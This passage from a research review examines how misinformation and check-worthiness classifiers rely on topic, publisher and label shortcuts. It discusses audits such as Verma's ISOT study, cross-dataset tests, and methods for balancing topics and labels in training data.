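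Schlicht and colleagues also examined which words influenced the predictions and found that the detectors focused on places, such as the names of countries. F1 was 46.8 per cent for claims that mention a country or similar entity, compared with 37.9 for people and about 40 to 41 for organisations and numbers. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 17 to 23 points. The team suspects that this focus comes from the Arabic training data, where about three quarters of the examples contain such names. It does not report that share separately for tweets that are not check-worthy, so it is unclear whether country names predict the label. Schlicht and colleagues still recommend balancing topics across the training languages, because the mix of topics appeared to affect which language's adapter the detector relied on.

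### Datasets that disagree about what is worth checking

*Is checkworthiness generalizable?* (Nenno, 2024) offers a rival explanation for poor results on new data, which is that the datasets define "check-worthy" differently. Some annotators judged whether the public would want to know if a claim is true, while others judged whether a professional should check it. In several datasets, a sentence counts as check-worthy only if a fact-checker published an article about it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022) describes an even wider range of definitions, some of which require only a checkable statement about the world.

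Fact-checkers disagree about which claims to check. Nenno cites a collection of US presidential debates in which nine organisations checked 880 sentences between them, but only one sentence was checked by all nine.

Nenno trained nine models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. Models trained on ClaimBuster, a large set of sentences from US presidential debates, had a mean F1 of 0.69 on ClaimBuster and 0.42 on other datasets. For models trained on the pandemic tweets of CheckThat! 2022, mean F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.26, slightly worse than assigning labels at random.

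The most convincing evidence for this argument comes from sentences that appear in more than one dataset. ClaimBuster shares 2,680 sentences with another debate dataset, ClaimRank, and their labels agree on only 79 per cent of them. For the sentences ClaimBuster shares with two CheckThat! datasets, agreement is 76 per cent. The topic and vocabulary of a shared sentence are identical in both datasets. When its labels differ, a detector that sees only the sentence cannot match both, so the errors can be explained without a shortcut.

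Nenno then tried to determine whether spurious correlations or inconsistent labels caused most of the loss. He used a training method called LISA, which blends pairs of examples with opposite labels so that features peculiar to one dataset no longer go with a single label. If spurious correlations were the main cause, blending should recover most of the loss. For a BERT model trained on ClaimBuster, it added only one to three points on other datasets. Because performance on most other datasets stayed well below that on the original one, Nenno concludes that inconsistent labels are probably the main cause.

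That conclusion fits the debate data better than the pandemic data. When Nenno trained the model on pandemic tweets, blending added 5 points on ClaimBuster, 16 on Indian political debates and 33 on MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites. Such gains would be expected if the model had learned more spurious correlations from a single-topic corpus. The MultiFC gain should be read cautiously, because the dataset contains only check-worthy claims and the score is therefore recall, which would also rise if the model flagged more of everything. Nenno also acknowledges that LISA does not remove every spurious correlation, so the remaining loss need not come from the labels.

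Differing definitions do not explain the Arabic results well. Most of those tweets come from one contest, and adding 200 tweets from the new topic would not have helped so consistently if the labels were arbitrary. The results also do not show that the detector relied on keywords. It may have lacked the new topic's vocabulary, or the annotators may have judged tweets about feminists check-worthy for different reasons than tweets about a war.

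### Detectors trained on pandemic tweets

For verifiable claims, the most suggestive evidence is in the appendix of a large comparison by Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models*. One of their training sets was LESA, 38,282 tweets about the pandemic whose annotators had marked factually verifiable claims. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the English version and tested it on three kinds of text:

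| Test data | Positive examples found | Other texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LESA (pandemic tweets) | 77% | 6% |
| NewsClaims (pandemic news articles) | 68% | 31% |
| ClaimBuster (US presidential debates) | 4% | 8% |

The detector still worked fairly well when it was moved from tweets about the pandemic to news articles about it. On political debates it found almost no claims, and it was more likely to flag a sentence it should have ignored than one it should have flagged. A second language model, XLM-RoBERTa, found 66 per cent of the claims in the news articles and almost none in the debates.

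A difference in definitions could explain many of the false positives in the news articles, because NewsClaims counts only a few kinds of claim about the virus. It cannot easily explain the misses in the debates. ClaimBuster's positive examples are check-worthy, and therefore verifiable, so a detector of verifiable claims should have found them.

The pattern is close to what the keyword rule in the invented corpus would produce, with false positives on the dominant topic and false negatives on other topics. But debates differ from tweets and news in more than topic, since they consist of spoken sentences that are often short and depend on what came before. A fairer test would use tweets about politics, labeled by the same annotators with the same instructions.

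Kula (2024), in *Multilingual Models for Check-Worthy Social Media Posts Detection*, trained one detector of verifiable claims on pandemic tweets and another on a broader collection, but tested both on pandemic tweets. The broader collection raised recall from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowered accuracy from 0.752 to 0.733. These figures do not show how either detector performs on other topics. The broader collection may have introduced a new shortcut, because all the posts Kula added from fact-checking data were positive and all the sentences added from political debates were negative. The debate sentences were also much shorter than the other texts, so Kula joined them in threes to keep the model from relying on length.

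Kula sorted the test posts into four groups by length and found that recall was six points higher for the longest group than for the shortest. This comparison directly measures the effect of a superficial cue on a detector of verifiable claims, but the cue is length rather than a topic word.

Other work on these detectors is relevant to this question but does not settle it. *ContextClaim* (2026) reports that "covid-19" and "coronavirus" appear in a substantial proportion of the CheckThat! 2022 training tweets. This is unsurprising in a corpus about COVID-19 and does not show how a model uses the words. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga gave their detector extra information about the names in each post, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a place, and its scores rose by only about one point. The small gain does not show that names are unimportant to the detector, because the names were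 already in the text it was given.

No published study appears to have directly measured how much verifiable-claim detectors rely on keywords, for example by swapping words in claims and opinions. There are good reasons to expect these detectors to mistake opinions about the pandemic for claims and to miss claims on other subjects, but nobody has yet shown how many of their errors topic words cause.

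## Fake-news classifiers tested on new topics and periods

Researchers have run similar tests on classifiers that label whole news articles as real or fake, or as reliable or unreliable. Besides topic, these classifiers can use the outlet as a shortcut, like the model that Bašić and colleagues examined, because many dataset builders give every article its outlet's label. Holding out a topic does not remove this shortcut if the same outlets also write about the test topic. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with tests on new sources and new periods to judge the size of the topic effect.

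### Verma's audit of the ISOT corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited ISOT Fake News, one of the article datasets that failed both the keyword test and the date test. The dataset contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers routinely report F1 scores above 0.98 on it.

Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east", for fake ones. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it scored an F1 of 1.000. Any system that takes the field as an input can therefore separate real from fake articles without using the title or text.

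Verma then discarded the field and removed two other giveaways, the name "Reuters" and duplicate articles. The name appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4 per cent of the test articles appear word for word in the training data. Removing both giveaways lowered the F1 of a logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981. The same model still scored 0.933 when trained on 543 articles instead of 27,177, and 0.926 without the 1,000 words with the largest weights.

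Verma concludes that the remaining signal is editorial style spread over the whole text. The 20 words with the largest weights partly support this. "Said" and the names of weekdays are typical of agency reports, and "video", "image" and "getty" are typical of web pages. But "obama", "hillary" and "gop" are also among the 20. Deleting words does not separate style from topic, because a classifier without "hillary" can still use "clinton".

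### Separating the label mix from the loss of ranking ability

Verma trained classifiers on real articles about politics and fake articles from three of the six fake-news subject categories, then tested them on Reuters' world news and fake articles from the other three. The best linear classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, had an F1 of 0.991 on a random split and 0.807 on the held-out topics.

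Fake articles made up 46.1 per cent of the random test set but only 11.9 per cent of this one, which lowers precision by itself. Verma used resampling to estimate how much of the fall this explains. With approximate counts worked out from the published rates, the procedure is:

1. Keep all the fake articles in the test set. There are about 1,310, and the classifier caught 95 per cent of them.
2. Calculate how many real articles would restore the original base rate. The answer is 1,310 × 0.539/0.461, or about 1,530, out of 9,710.
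3. Draw that many real articles at random, leave the classifier's decisions unchanged, and compute F1.
4. Repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 530 of the 9,710 real articles, or 5.5 per cent. A sample of 1,530 real articles contains about 84 of these errors, so precision rises from 0.70 to 0.94 while recall stays at 0.95, giving an F1 of 0.943.

Verma therefore attributes most of the 18-point fall to the label mix and a badly placed threshold, the score above which the classifier calls an article fake. However, the share attributed to each cause depends on the order in which they are calculated. On the random test, the classifier had flagged only 24 of 4,186 real articles, or 0.6 per cent. If its error rates had stayed the same and only the share of fake articles had fallen, F1 would have been about 0.97, a drop of about two points. The higher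 error rates alone would have lowered F1 by about five points. Together, the two changes lowered it by 18 points, because the false positive rate was more than nine times as high and real articles made up a much larger share of the test set.

Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks the articles, fell by 5.2 points, from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma attributes the whole drop to worse ranking because average precision does not depend on the threshold. But it does depend on the base rate, so some of the drop may come from a change in the label mix.

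ROC-AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the ranking remained good, but the classifier put about one pair in 80 in the wrong order, compared with one in 2,000 before. The best possible threshold would have raised F1 on the new topics from 0.807 to 0.889, but a developer would need labelled articles on those topics to find it.

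### Why DistilBERT lost more

Verma repeated the test with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that is still far larger than the linear model.

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 at the original base rate | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
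| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT was better on the random split and much worse on new topics. On the new topics, it caught nearly all the fake articles but also flagged about 77 per cent of the real ones. The usual check during development would not have revealed this problem, because the model had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training topics. F1 on the new topics averaged 0.258 over five runs, and even the best run had a lower average precision than the linear model, so an unlucky run does not explain the result.

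Verma attributes this to the ISOT dataset, in which no publisher has both true and false articles, so training does not reward a model for judging truth instead of recognising the publisher. A more capable model then fits the differences between publishers more exactly, and its performance drops more when the cues change. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that deeper networks relied more on easy cues.

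The set-up may have contributed too. DistilBERT received punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed from the linear model's input. These may have given DistilBERT extra shortcuts that fail on new topics, although Verma argues that they could only have helped it. DistilBERT also read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. Doubling that limit made no difference on the random split, but Verma did not try it on the new topics.

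### Publisher style or topic

Verma warns that the subject field also reflects the section of a publication and the time of collection, so the test changes several things at once. The errors give some evidence about which change mattered. Most of the fall comes from real articles classified as fake. The linear classifier's recall dropped by only four points, and DistilBERT's hardly changed. All the real articles, in both training and test, come from Reuters, so an unfamiliar publisher cannot explain these false positives.

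DistilBERT labelled about three quarters of Reuters' world news as fake, so it had probably learned something narrower than Reuters' general style, such as how the agency covers politics. Topic words are probably part of that, although Reuters' politics and world news reports may also differ in format. Publisher style therefore seems to explain the high scores on ISOT better than it explains the drop on new topics.

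The fake articles are less informative. The corpus does not identify their publishers, so articles on a new subject may also come from a new website. Verma removed only exact duplicates, so lightly edited copies of the same fake story could have appeared under both training and test subjects, which would have kept recall high.

Classifiers can also reach near-perfect scores when both classes cover similar topics. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that combines articles from five propaganda sites with mainstream articles, chosen by date and by keywords about the war in Ukraine. The two groups cover nine topics in broadly similar proportions. Even so, RoBERTa separated the English articles with 99.7 per cent accuracy, and a model based on word frequencies reached 98.5 per cent.

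Source style is one likely reason, and genre is another, since opinion pieces make up more than three quarters of the propaganda articles. Topic words may still have contributed, because nine topics are a coarse division and the two groups could cover different people or incidents within the same topic.

### Later articles and a different corpus

Verma also split ISOT by date, training on the earliest 70 per cent of the articles and testing on the last 20 per cent. The linear classifier's F1 was 0.977, or 0.991 at the original base rate, the same as on the random split. DistilBERT scored 0.992. The later articles must cover many new events, but most of the corpus dates from 2016 and 2017, and publishers' styles changed little in that time. Testing on later articles can therefore miss a shortcut that testing on new topics would reveal.

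Finally, Verma trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. All the classifiers were less accurate than simply labelling every statement real, which is right 56 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the classifiers had not learned to judge truth, but weak evidence about the role of topic. LIAR is about politics, as is much of ISOT, but its statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles. Thibault and colleagues also found that many short claims are impossible to judge without a search, so a classifier that used no shortcuts might do little better. Performance appears to drop less between more similar corpora. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer used four English fake-news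 corpora and report that performance fell by 20 per cent across domains.

### Several kinds of change in one collection

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark for comparing different kinds of change within one collection. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each article's label comes from its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers. To make it harder for classifiers to rely on recognising the publisher, the team removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves.

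They trained a version of DeBERTa on the articles with most of its weights frozen, and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. MCC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a random one. It is less sensitive to the base rate than F1, so it is better for comparing results across test sets. In the table, "familiar" means held-out articles of the same kind as the training data. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

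| Kind of change | Articles held out for the test | MCC, familiar | MCC, held out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random articles | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Event | Articles with COVID-19 keywords | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | The smallest of ten topics, about 20% of articles | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | The smallest publishers, about 20% of articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Time | Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
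| Political bias | Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Political bias | Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Misinformation type | Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Misinformation type | "Questionable sources", such as propaganda sites | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The classifier did slightly better on the pandemic than on familiar events, whereas Wu and Hooi's models did far worse on new events in Twitter15. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic in much the same way as about everything else. The labels may also explain the difference, because tweets about one event mostly share a label in Twitter15, while reliable and unreliable publishers both cover the big events in misinfo-general. In 2020, reliable publishers wrote 70.9 per cent of the articles on health and COVID-19 and 70.7 per cent of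 all articles. If other events are similarly mixed, their names were little help in predicting whether a publisher was reliable.

The pandemic test was also fairly easy. The classifier had already been trained on articles from many of the publishers, and keywords such as "mask" and "lockdown" added articles about other subjects to the test set.

New topics and new publishers each lowered the score by roughly a fifth. The two test sets overlapped only slightly more than random samples would, so publishers' specialising in certain topics probably doesn't explain the topic result. The similarity between the two drops depends on how varied the training data is. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher in each rating category, the drop in score on new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. Corpora like ISOT, which takes all its real news from a single publisher,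 are much closer to this second case.

The loss over time is harder to interpret. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on every year from 2019 to 2022, but only 0.31 to 0.34 on 2017. The 2017 edition has far fewer publishers than the later ones, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that differences between the editions are responsible. Time may therefore account for little of the average loss of 0.13.

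Performance fell most in the political-bias test, but this test also changes the publishers and probably their vocabulary and the subjects they cover most. Still, it shows that a classifier trained on unreliable news from one side of politics can fail to detect it on the other.

### Earlier tests on unseen websites

*Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020) provides the clearest comparison between performance on new topics and on new websites. It uses 103,219 documents from 223 websites, each labelled by the credibility of its site. BERT had an accuracy of 99.8 per cent on a random split, 99.7 per cent on held-out topics and 79.6 per cent on held-out websites. A model that used only word frequencies scored 99.1, 98.9 and 70.8 per cent on the same tests.

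New topics made almost no difference in this test, but they may have been similar to topics in the training data. Przybyła used a topic model to sort the documents into 100 topics and held out about a fifth of them at a time. Some topics were closely related. For example, two were about comparisons of Donald Trump with his predecessor and his election rival, and one could have been in the training data while the other was in the test.

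Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, found a similar drop in performance on new sources in NELA, the series of news collections from which misinfo-general later took its articles. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96.9 per cent on a random split to an average of 80.4 per cent over five splits that tested it on websites missing from the training data. Accuracy varied across those five splits, with a standard deviation of 12 points, because some unseen sites resembled the training sites much more than others.

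To see whether the model could succeed by memorising websites, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the sites, so that the labels were unrelated to reliability. RoBERTa still reached 95.0 per cent on a random split, which it could only have done by learning each site's label. The team also trained models on 2018 articles, tested them on each month of 2019, and found no clear decline over the year.

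Zhou and colleagues then looked at the titles of articles from unseen websites. They found that words from sports news were associated with correct predictions and words from political news with errors. This did not surprise them, since people have more to gain from distorting political news than sports news.

A topical shortcut could produce the same pattern. In misinfo-general's 2020 data, reliable publishers wrote 86 per cent of the articles on entertainment and sports but only 64 per cent of those on US federal elections. If the 2018 data had a similar imbalance, a model could usually classify a sports article from an unknown site correctly by guessing "reliable" from its topic. Zhou and colleagues report which words were associated with errors but not the accuracy for each topic, so their analysis cannot distinguish the two explanations.

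### The topic effect beside source and time

The table shows how much each study's results changed from familiar to new material, in points on a scale of 100. The measures differ, so comparisons are most reliable within a row.

| Classifier | Measure | New topics | New sources | New period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, linear | F1 at the original base rate | −4.8 | – | +0.1 |
| Verma, DistilBERT | F1 at the original base rate | −31.1 | – | −0.1 |
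| Przybyła, BERT | Accuracy | −0.1 | −20.2 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa | Accuracy | – | −16.6 | No clear trend |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, DeBERTa | MCC × 100 | −8 | −10 | −13 |

In both studies that tested new sources and new topics, classifiers' performance dropped more on new sources. The difference was large in Przybyła's study and small in the one by Verhoeven and colleagues. A new period seems to reduce performance least, if the exception in misinfo-general is due to how the editions were collected.

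The topic effect ranges from almost nothing to 31 points, and the variety of the training data probably explains much of this range. Przybyła's classifiers were trained on credible articles about dozens of subjects before being tested on a new one, while Verma's were trained on real articles about only one subject, which gave them little basis for recognizing real news about anything else.

These tests may also understate how much classifiers rely on topic. If a classifier can recognise the website, it has little need for topic words, so holding out a topic will hardly affect its accuracy. On an unknown website it has to use something else, and topic words are an obvious candidate, so some of the 20 points that BERT lost on new websites could be topic errors. None of the four studies compares familiar topics with new ones on new websites, which would test this.

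Holding out a topic is also a mild test of a spurious topical correlation. It prevents the classifier from learning to associate that topic with a label, but it does not test what happens when a learned association becomes wrong. Such an association causes more errors when a familiar topic returns with a different mix of labels, for example when accurate reports about a vaccine begin to outnumber false ones. To measure this effect, researchers have to change the link between topic and label deliberately, as Wan and colleagues did.

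## Balancing topics and labels in the training data

Developers can also weaken the link between topic and label before training, so that a classifier gains little from learning it. They can discard some posts, weight some posts more heavily than others, or add posts of missing kinds. These methods all require developers to know the topics in advance, and adding posts can create a new shortcut.

### Equal labels within each topic

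Topic balancing means giving every topic the same mix of labels. Equal totals for each label are not enough. The invented corpus has 5,000 posts with each label, but the keyword rule is still the most accurate classifier because 75 per cent of the pandemic posts are verifiable, compared with 12.5 per cent of the posts on other topics.

The usual weights for unequal labels therefore have no effect here. Ehrhart, Troncy and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection in Russo-Ukrainian Conflict Tweets*, give each post the weight *N*/(*k* × *n*), where *N* is the number of posts, *k* the number of labels and *n* the number of posts that share its label. In the invented corpus, the weight is 10,000/(2 × 5,000) = 1 for every post.

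Equalising the number of posts per topic doesn't help either. If the developer discards 2,000 pandemic posts at random, each topic has 4,000 posts, but the shares of verifiable posts stay at 75 and 12.5 per cent. Equal numbers are more useful in a test set, where they stop one topic from dominating the average score. *MANTIS* (2026), a stress test for fake-news detectors, takes 150 posts on each of nine topics from the Chinese dataset Weibo21, in which 2,669 of 9,592 posts are about society. A detector could still do well on such a test by predicting each topic's more common label, unless the labels are also balanced within topics.

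### Discarding, weighting or adding posts

The table shows what each method does to the invented corpus.

| | Pandemic, verifiable | Pandemic, not verifiable | Other, verifiable | Other, not verifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 4,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| After discarding posts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Weight per post | 0.67 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 | – |
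| Posts × weight | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| After adding posts | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 16,000 |

Any of these methods makes the pandemic's name equally common under both labels, so it no longer affects the odds. The best classifier then relies only on the content cue and is right for 67 per cent of posts on either topic. It also finds two thirds of the verifiable claims about other subjects, whereas the keyword rule found none.

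However, accuracy falls from 80 to 67 per cent on a random sample of the original corpus. A developer who used an ordinary held-out set would conclude that balancing had made the classifier worse. To see the benefit, they need a balanced test set or separate scores for each combination of topic and label.

The simplest method is to discard posts, which is called subsampling. Within each topic, the developer keeps all the posts with the rarer label and an equal number of the others, chosen at random. This leaves 4,000 posts and wastes 60 per cent of the annotators' work. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines a stricter version that cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Here that would leave four groups of 500 posts. It would also make the topics equally large, which is not needed to break the link between topic and label.

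Weighting keeps all the posts but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight is

*w* = P(topic) × P(label) / P(topic, label)

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) credits the method to Kamiran and Calders and applies it to sensitive attributes such as race in place of topic. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains that the numerator is the share of the data that a combination of attribute and label would have if the two were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. In the invented corpus, verifiable posts on other subjects would make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent if topic and label were independent, but they make up 5 per cent, so each gets a weight of 4.

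Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the invented corpus this is 10,000²/17,143, or about 5,800 posts. That is more than the 4,000 left by subsampling, but a fifth of the total weight is now on only 500 posts, the verifiable ones on other subjects.

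A large network can memorise those 500 posts. Once it classifies them correctly and confidently, their error is close to zero, so multiplying it by a weight has little effect. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which weighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment, while subsampling did not depend on that timing.

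Ehrhart and colleagues' baseline for a 2025 contest also suggests that weighting cannot make up for a lack of examples. Only 364 of its 34,538 training tweets about the war in Ukraine were misinformation. Their formula gives each of these a weight of about 47, and they also sampled misinformation tweets more often during training. The classifier had a precision of 0.98 but a recall of only 0.31, which they attribute to overfitting on the few examples.

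Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared balancing with more elaborate methods on clinical notes and hate-speech data. Their spurious cue was the source of a text rather than its topic. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test they reversed the ratio. They measured accuracy in the worst combination of source and label, averaged over three datasets:

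- Ordinary training scored 0.57.
- Repeating texts from the rarer combinations scored 0.64.
- Discarding texts from the more common combinations scored 0.65.
- The best of 15 more complex methods scored 0.62.

Balancing was thus the best option, but the worst group's accuracy on one of the clinical datasets was still only 0.47. Tan and colleagues had just two sources to balance, and they warn that subsampling becomes much harder with many categories, because the rarest one limits how much data remains.

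### Adding the missing posts

To balance the invented corpus without discarding anything, a developer would need 3,000 more pandemic posts without a verifiable claim and 3,000 more verifiable posts on other subjects. One in eight posts on other subjects is verifiable, so annotators would have to read about 24,000 randomly chosen ones to find 3,000. Taking posts from a source that contains only the missing kind requires less labelling, but the classifier can then learn to use the source as a cue to the label.

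To balance topics and labels in the training data for their second classifier, Ehrhart and colleagues added 5,022 English tweets from the Fact-checking Observatory, a website that tracks posts linking to pages that fact-checkers have rated. On the official test set, recall rose from 0.31 to 0.56, precision fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.47 to 0.70. The system came first among 11 teams.

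The larger classifier also made more false positives on political opinions, sarcasm, remarks about deleted tweets and posts in languages other than English. Ehrhart and colleagues suggest that the errors on non-English posts may come from adding only English tweets. That is doubtful, because after the addition about 98 per cent of the misinformation tweets were in English, compared with 49 per cent of the others. A classifier that learned to associate English with misinformation would be less likely to flag a tweet in German.

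Comparing their scores gives a better reason to suspect a source cue. F1 on misinformation was 0.94 on validation tweets but only 0.70 on the official test. The validation tweets were drawn from the combined data, where about 93 per cent of the misinformation came from the new source. The classifier may have learned to recognise tweets from the Observatory, for example by their links, which stayed in the text. The official test could also simply have been harder.

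### Deciding which topic a post belongs to

Most corpora have no topic labels, so developers must create them. They can use the search terms used to collect each post, group similar posts with a topic model, train a topic classifier, or label the posts with a language model. All of these methods mislabel some posts, and even a modest error rate can undo much of the balancing.

Suppose a topic classifier assigns the wrong topic to one in ten posts in the invented corpus, regardless of their label. If the developer calculates the weights from these topics, verifiable posts will make up 62 per cent of the total weight among posts actually about the pandemic and 29 per cent among posts on other subjects. The content cue can change the decision only when this share is between one third and two thirds, so the best classifier would still reject every post on other subjects.

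Balancing the labels within a broad topic can leave its subtopics unbalanced. If 500 of 1,000 health posts are false, the topic is balanced overall. But if 400 of the posts are about vaccines and 360 of those are false, the word "vaccine" still predicts the label 90 per cent of the time. Dividing the topic further would reveal the imbalance, but narrow topics often have no posts with one of the labels. For example, all 80 Paul Walker posts in Twitter15 are labelled "true". Subsampling would discard them all, and weighting wouldn't help because there are no false posts about him to weight more heavily, so balancing that event would require new posts.

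Topics also differ in how much balancing they need. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a sampling method that evens out the labels in unbalanced topics while leaving nearly balanced ones mostly unchanged. It demonstrates the method on the 20 most common topics in its data.

### Sampling by topic and month

Developers can prevent some of the imbalance when they collect the posts. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, present FAINA, a corpus of Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. The corpus is for detecting fallacies, but the sampling method would also suit misinformation. They chose the tweets as follows:

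1. Search four years of tweets, from 2019 to 2022, with 436 keywords for the three topics.
2. Remove tweets with fewer than five words or symbols.
3. Rank the rest by likes and retweets within each month and topic.
4. Take the top ten from each list, skipping further tweets by an author whose more popular tweet is already included.

Sampling ten tweets per topic each month, across three topics and 48 months, gives 1,440 tweets, or 480 per topic. A surge of pandemic tweets in March 2020 could add at most ten public health tweets. Because every topic has the same number of tweets each month, a tweet's date also doesn't indicate its topic.

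A quota by topic and month does not balance the labels, because annotators add those later. If fallacies are more common in tweets about migration than in tweets about climate change, the corpus will have the same imbalance. A developer who wants to balance both topics and labels could sample by topic and month first, then subsample or weight by label within each topic. The quota also does not balance narrower subjects within a topic, so most public health tweets from 2020 could still be about COVID-19.

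### Balanced topics and separate sources

*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner, 2025) balances both topics and classes. The corpus has 2,603 texts on 14 topics in four classes (scientific, popular, alternative-medicine and disinformative). Seidlmayer and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each class within a topic, so the scarcest class limited the rest. For example, a shortage of suitable scientific papers on turmeric limited the number of texts on that topic in every class.

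They then tested the language model BioBERT on climate change, pandemics and urine, three subjects it had not been trained on. Its F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.88 on a standard test set, although its F1 on disinformative texts fell from 0.89 to 0.83. These results are encouraging, but they did not train a model on an unbalanced version of the corpus, so it is unclear how much the balancing contributed.

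The new texts also came from familiar sources, and each class has its own, such as the archive PubMed Central for scientific texts and the websites of Joseph Mercola and NaturalNews for disinformation. The texts cluster by source, and "Delhi" is among the influential words because many alternative-medicine studies come from India. A model could therefore do well on new topics by recognising the publisher. Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend further tests on entirely different sources.

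### MultiCW

MultiCW, Hyben and colleagues' dataset for detecting check-worthy claims, is balanced by language, label and writing style but not by topic. Its source datasets were uneven, with 152,702 formal check-worthy texts in English and 329 in Bulgarian. In 11 of the 16 languages, they had no texts of either style labelled "not check-worthy".

Hyben and colleagues limited each combination of language, style and label to 2,000 texts. They filled gaps in the informal texts with machine translations of English examples from the LESA dataset. The formal negatives are Wikipedia sentences, which they sampled to reflect how often topics occurred in the other data.

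They used a language model to estimate the mix of topics afterwards. It assigned 24 per cent of the texts to politics, 20 per cent to health and 22 per cent to a mixed category. The published shares add up to only about 75 per cent, so politics and health together could account for anything from 44 to 70 per cent. The shares are also not broken down by label, so we cannot tell from them whether "COVID-19" predicts either label.

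The table gives the accuracy of three models trained on MultiCW. LESA here is an older claim-detection model, not the dataset of the same name.

| Test texts | XLM-R (%) | mDeBERTa (%) | LESA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCW, all | 91.8 | 92.3 | 79 |
| MultiCW, informal | 87.2 | 87.5 | 70 |
| MultiCW, formal | 96.6 | 97.2 | 88 |
| Four new languages, all | 81.3 | 86.6 | 73 |
| Four new languages, informal | 73.4 | 83.0 | 65 |
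| Four new languages, formal | 89.5 | 90.2 | 82 |

Hyben and colleagues also gave the task to 15 language models without training them on it. The best, Nemotron-4 340B, was right 79 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 76 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 75. The smallest models were close to chance. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

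The high scores on formal texts may come partly from models recognising Wikipedia's encyclopedic prose. Hyben and colleagues labelled every Wikipedia sentence "not check-worthy" because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge, although a sentence about a vaccine's side effects could meet their own criteria for checking. The test in new languages would not expose this reliance on style because its formal negatives also come from Wikipedia. This explanation is still untested, but annotators could label a sample of the Wikipedia sentences one by one. If a trained model rejected the check-worthy ones as readily as the rest, it would probably be relying on the source.

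The results for individual languages suggest a similar problem with the translated texts. This table groups the languages by where their informal texts came from and averages the accuracy on all texts:

| Informal texts | Languages | mDeBERTa (%) | Nemotron-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original negatives | Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish, Turkish | 87.4 | 70.0 |
| Translated negatives, partly translated positives | Chinese, Czech, Russian, Slovak, Ukrainian | 91.8 | 82.6 |
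| Translated negatives, original positives | Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese | 96.8 | 84.5 |

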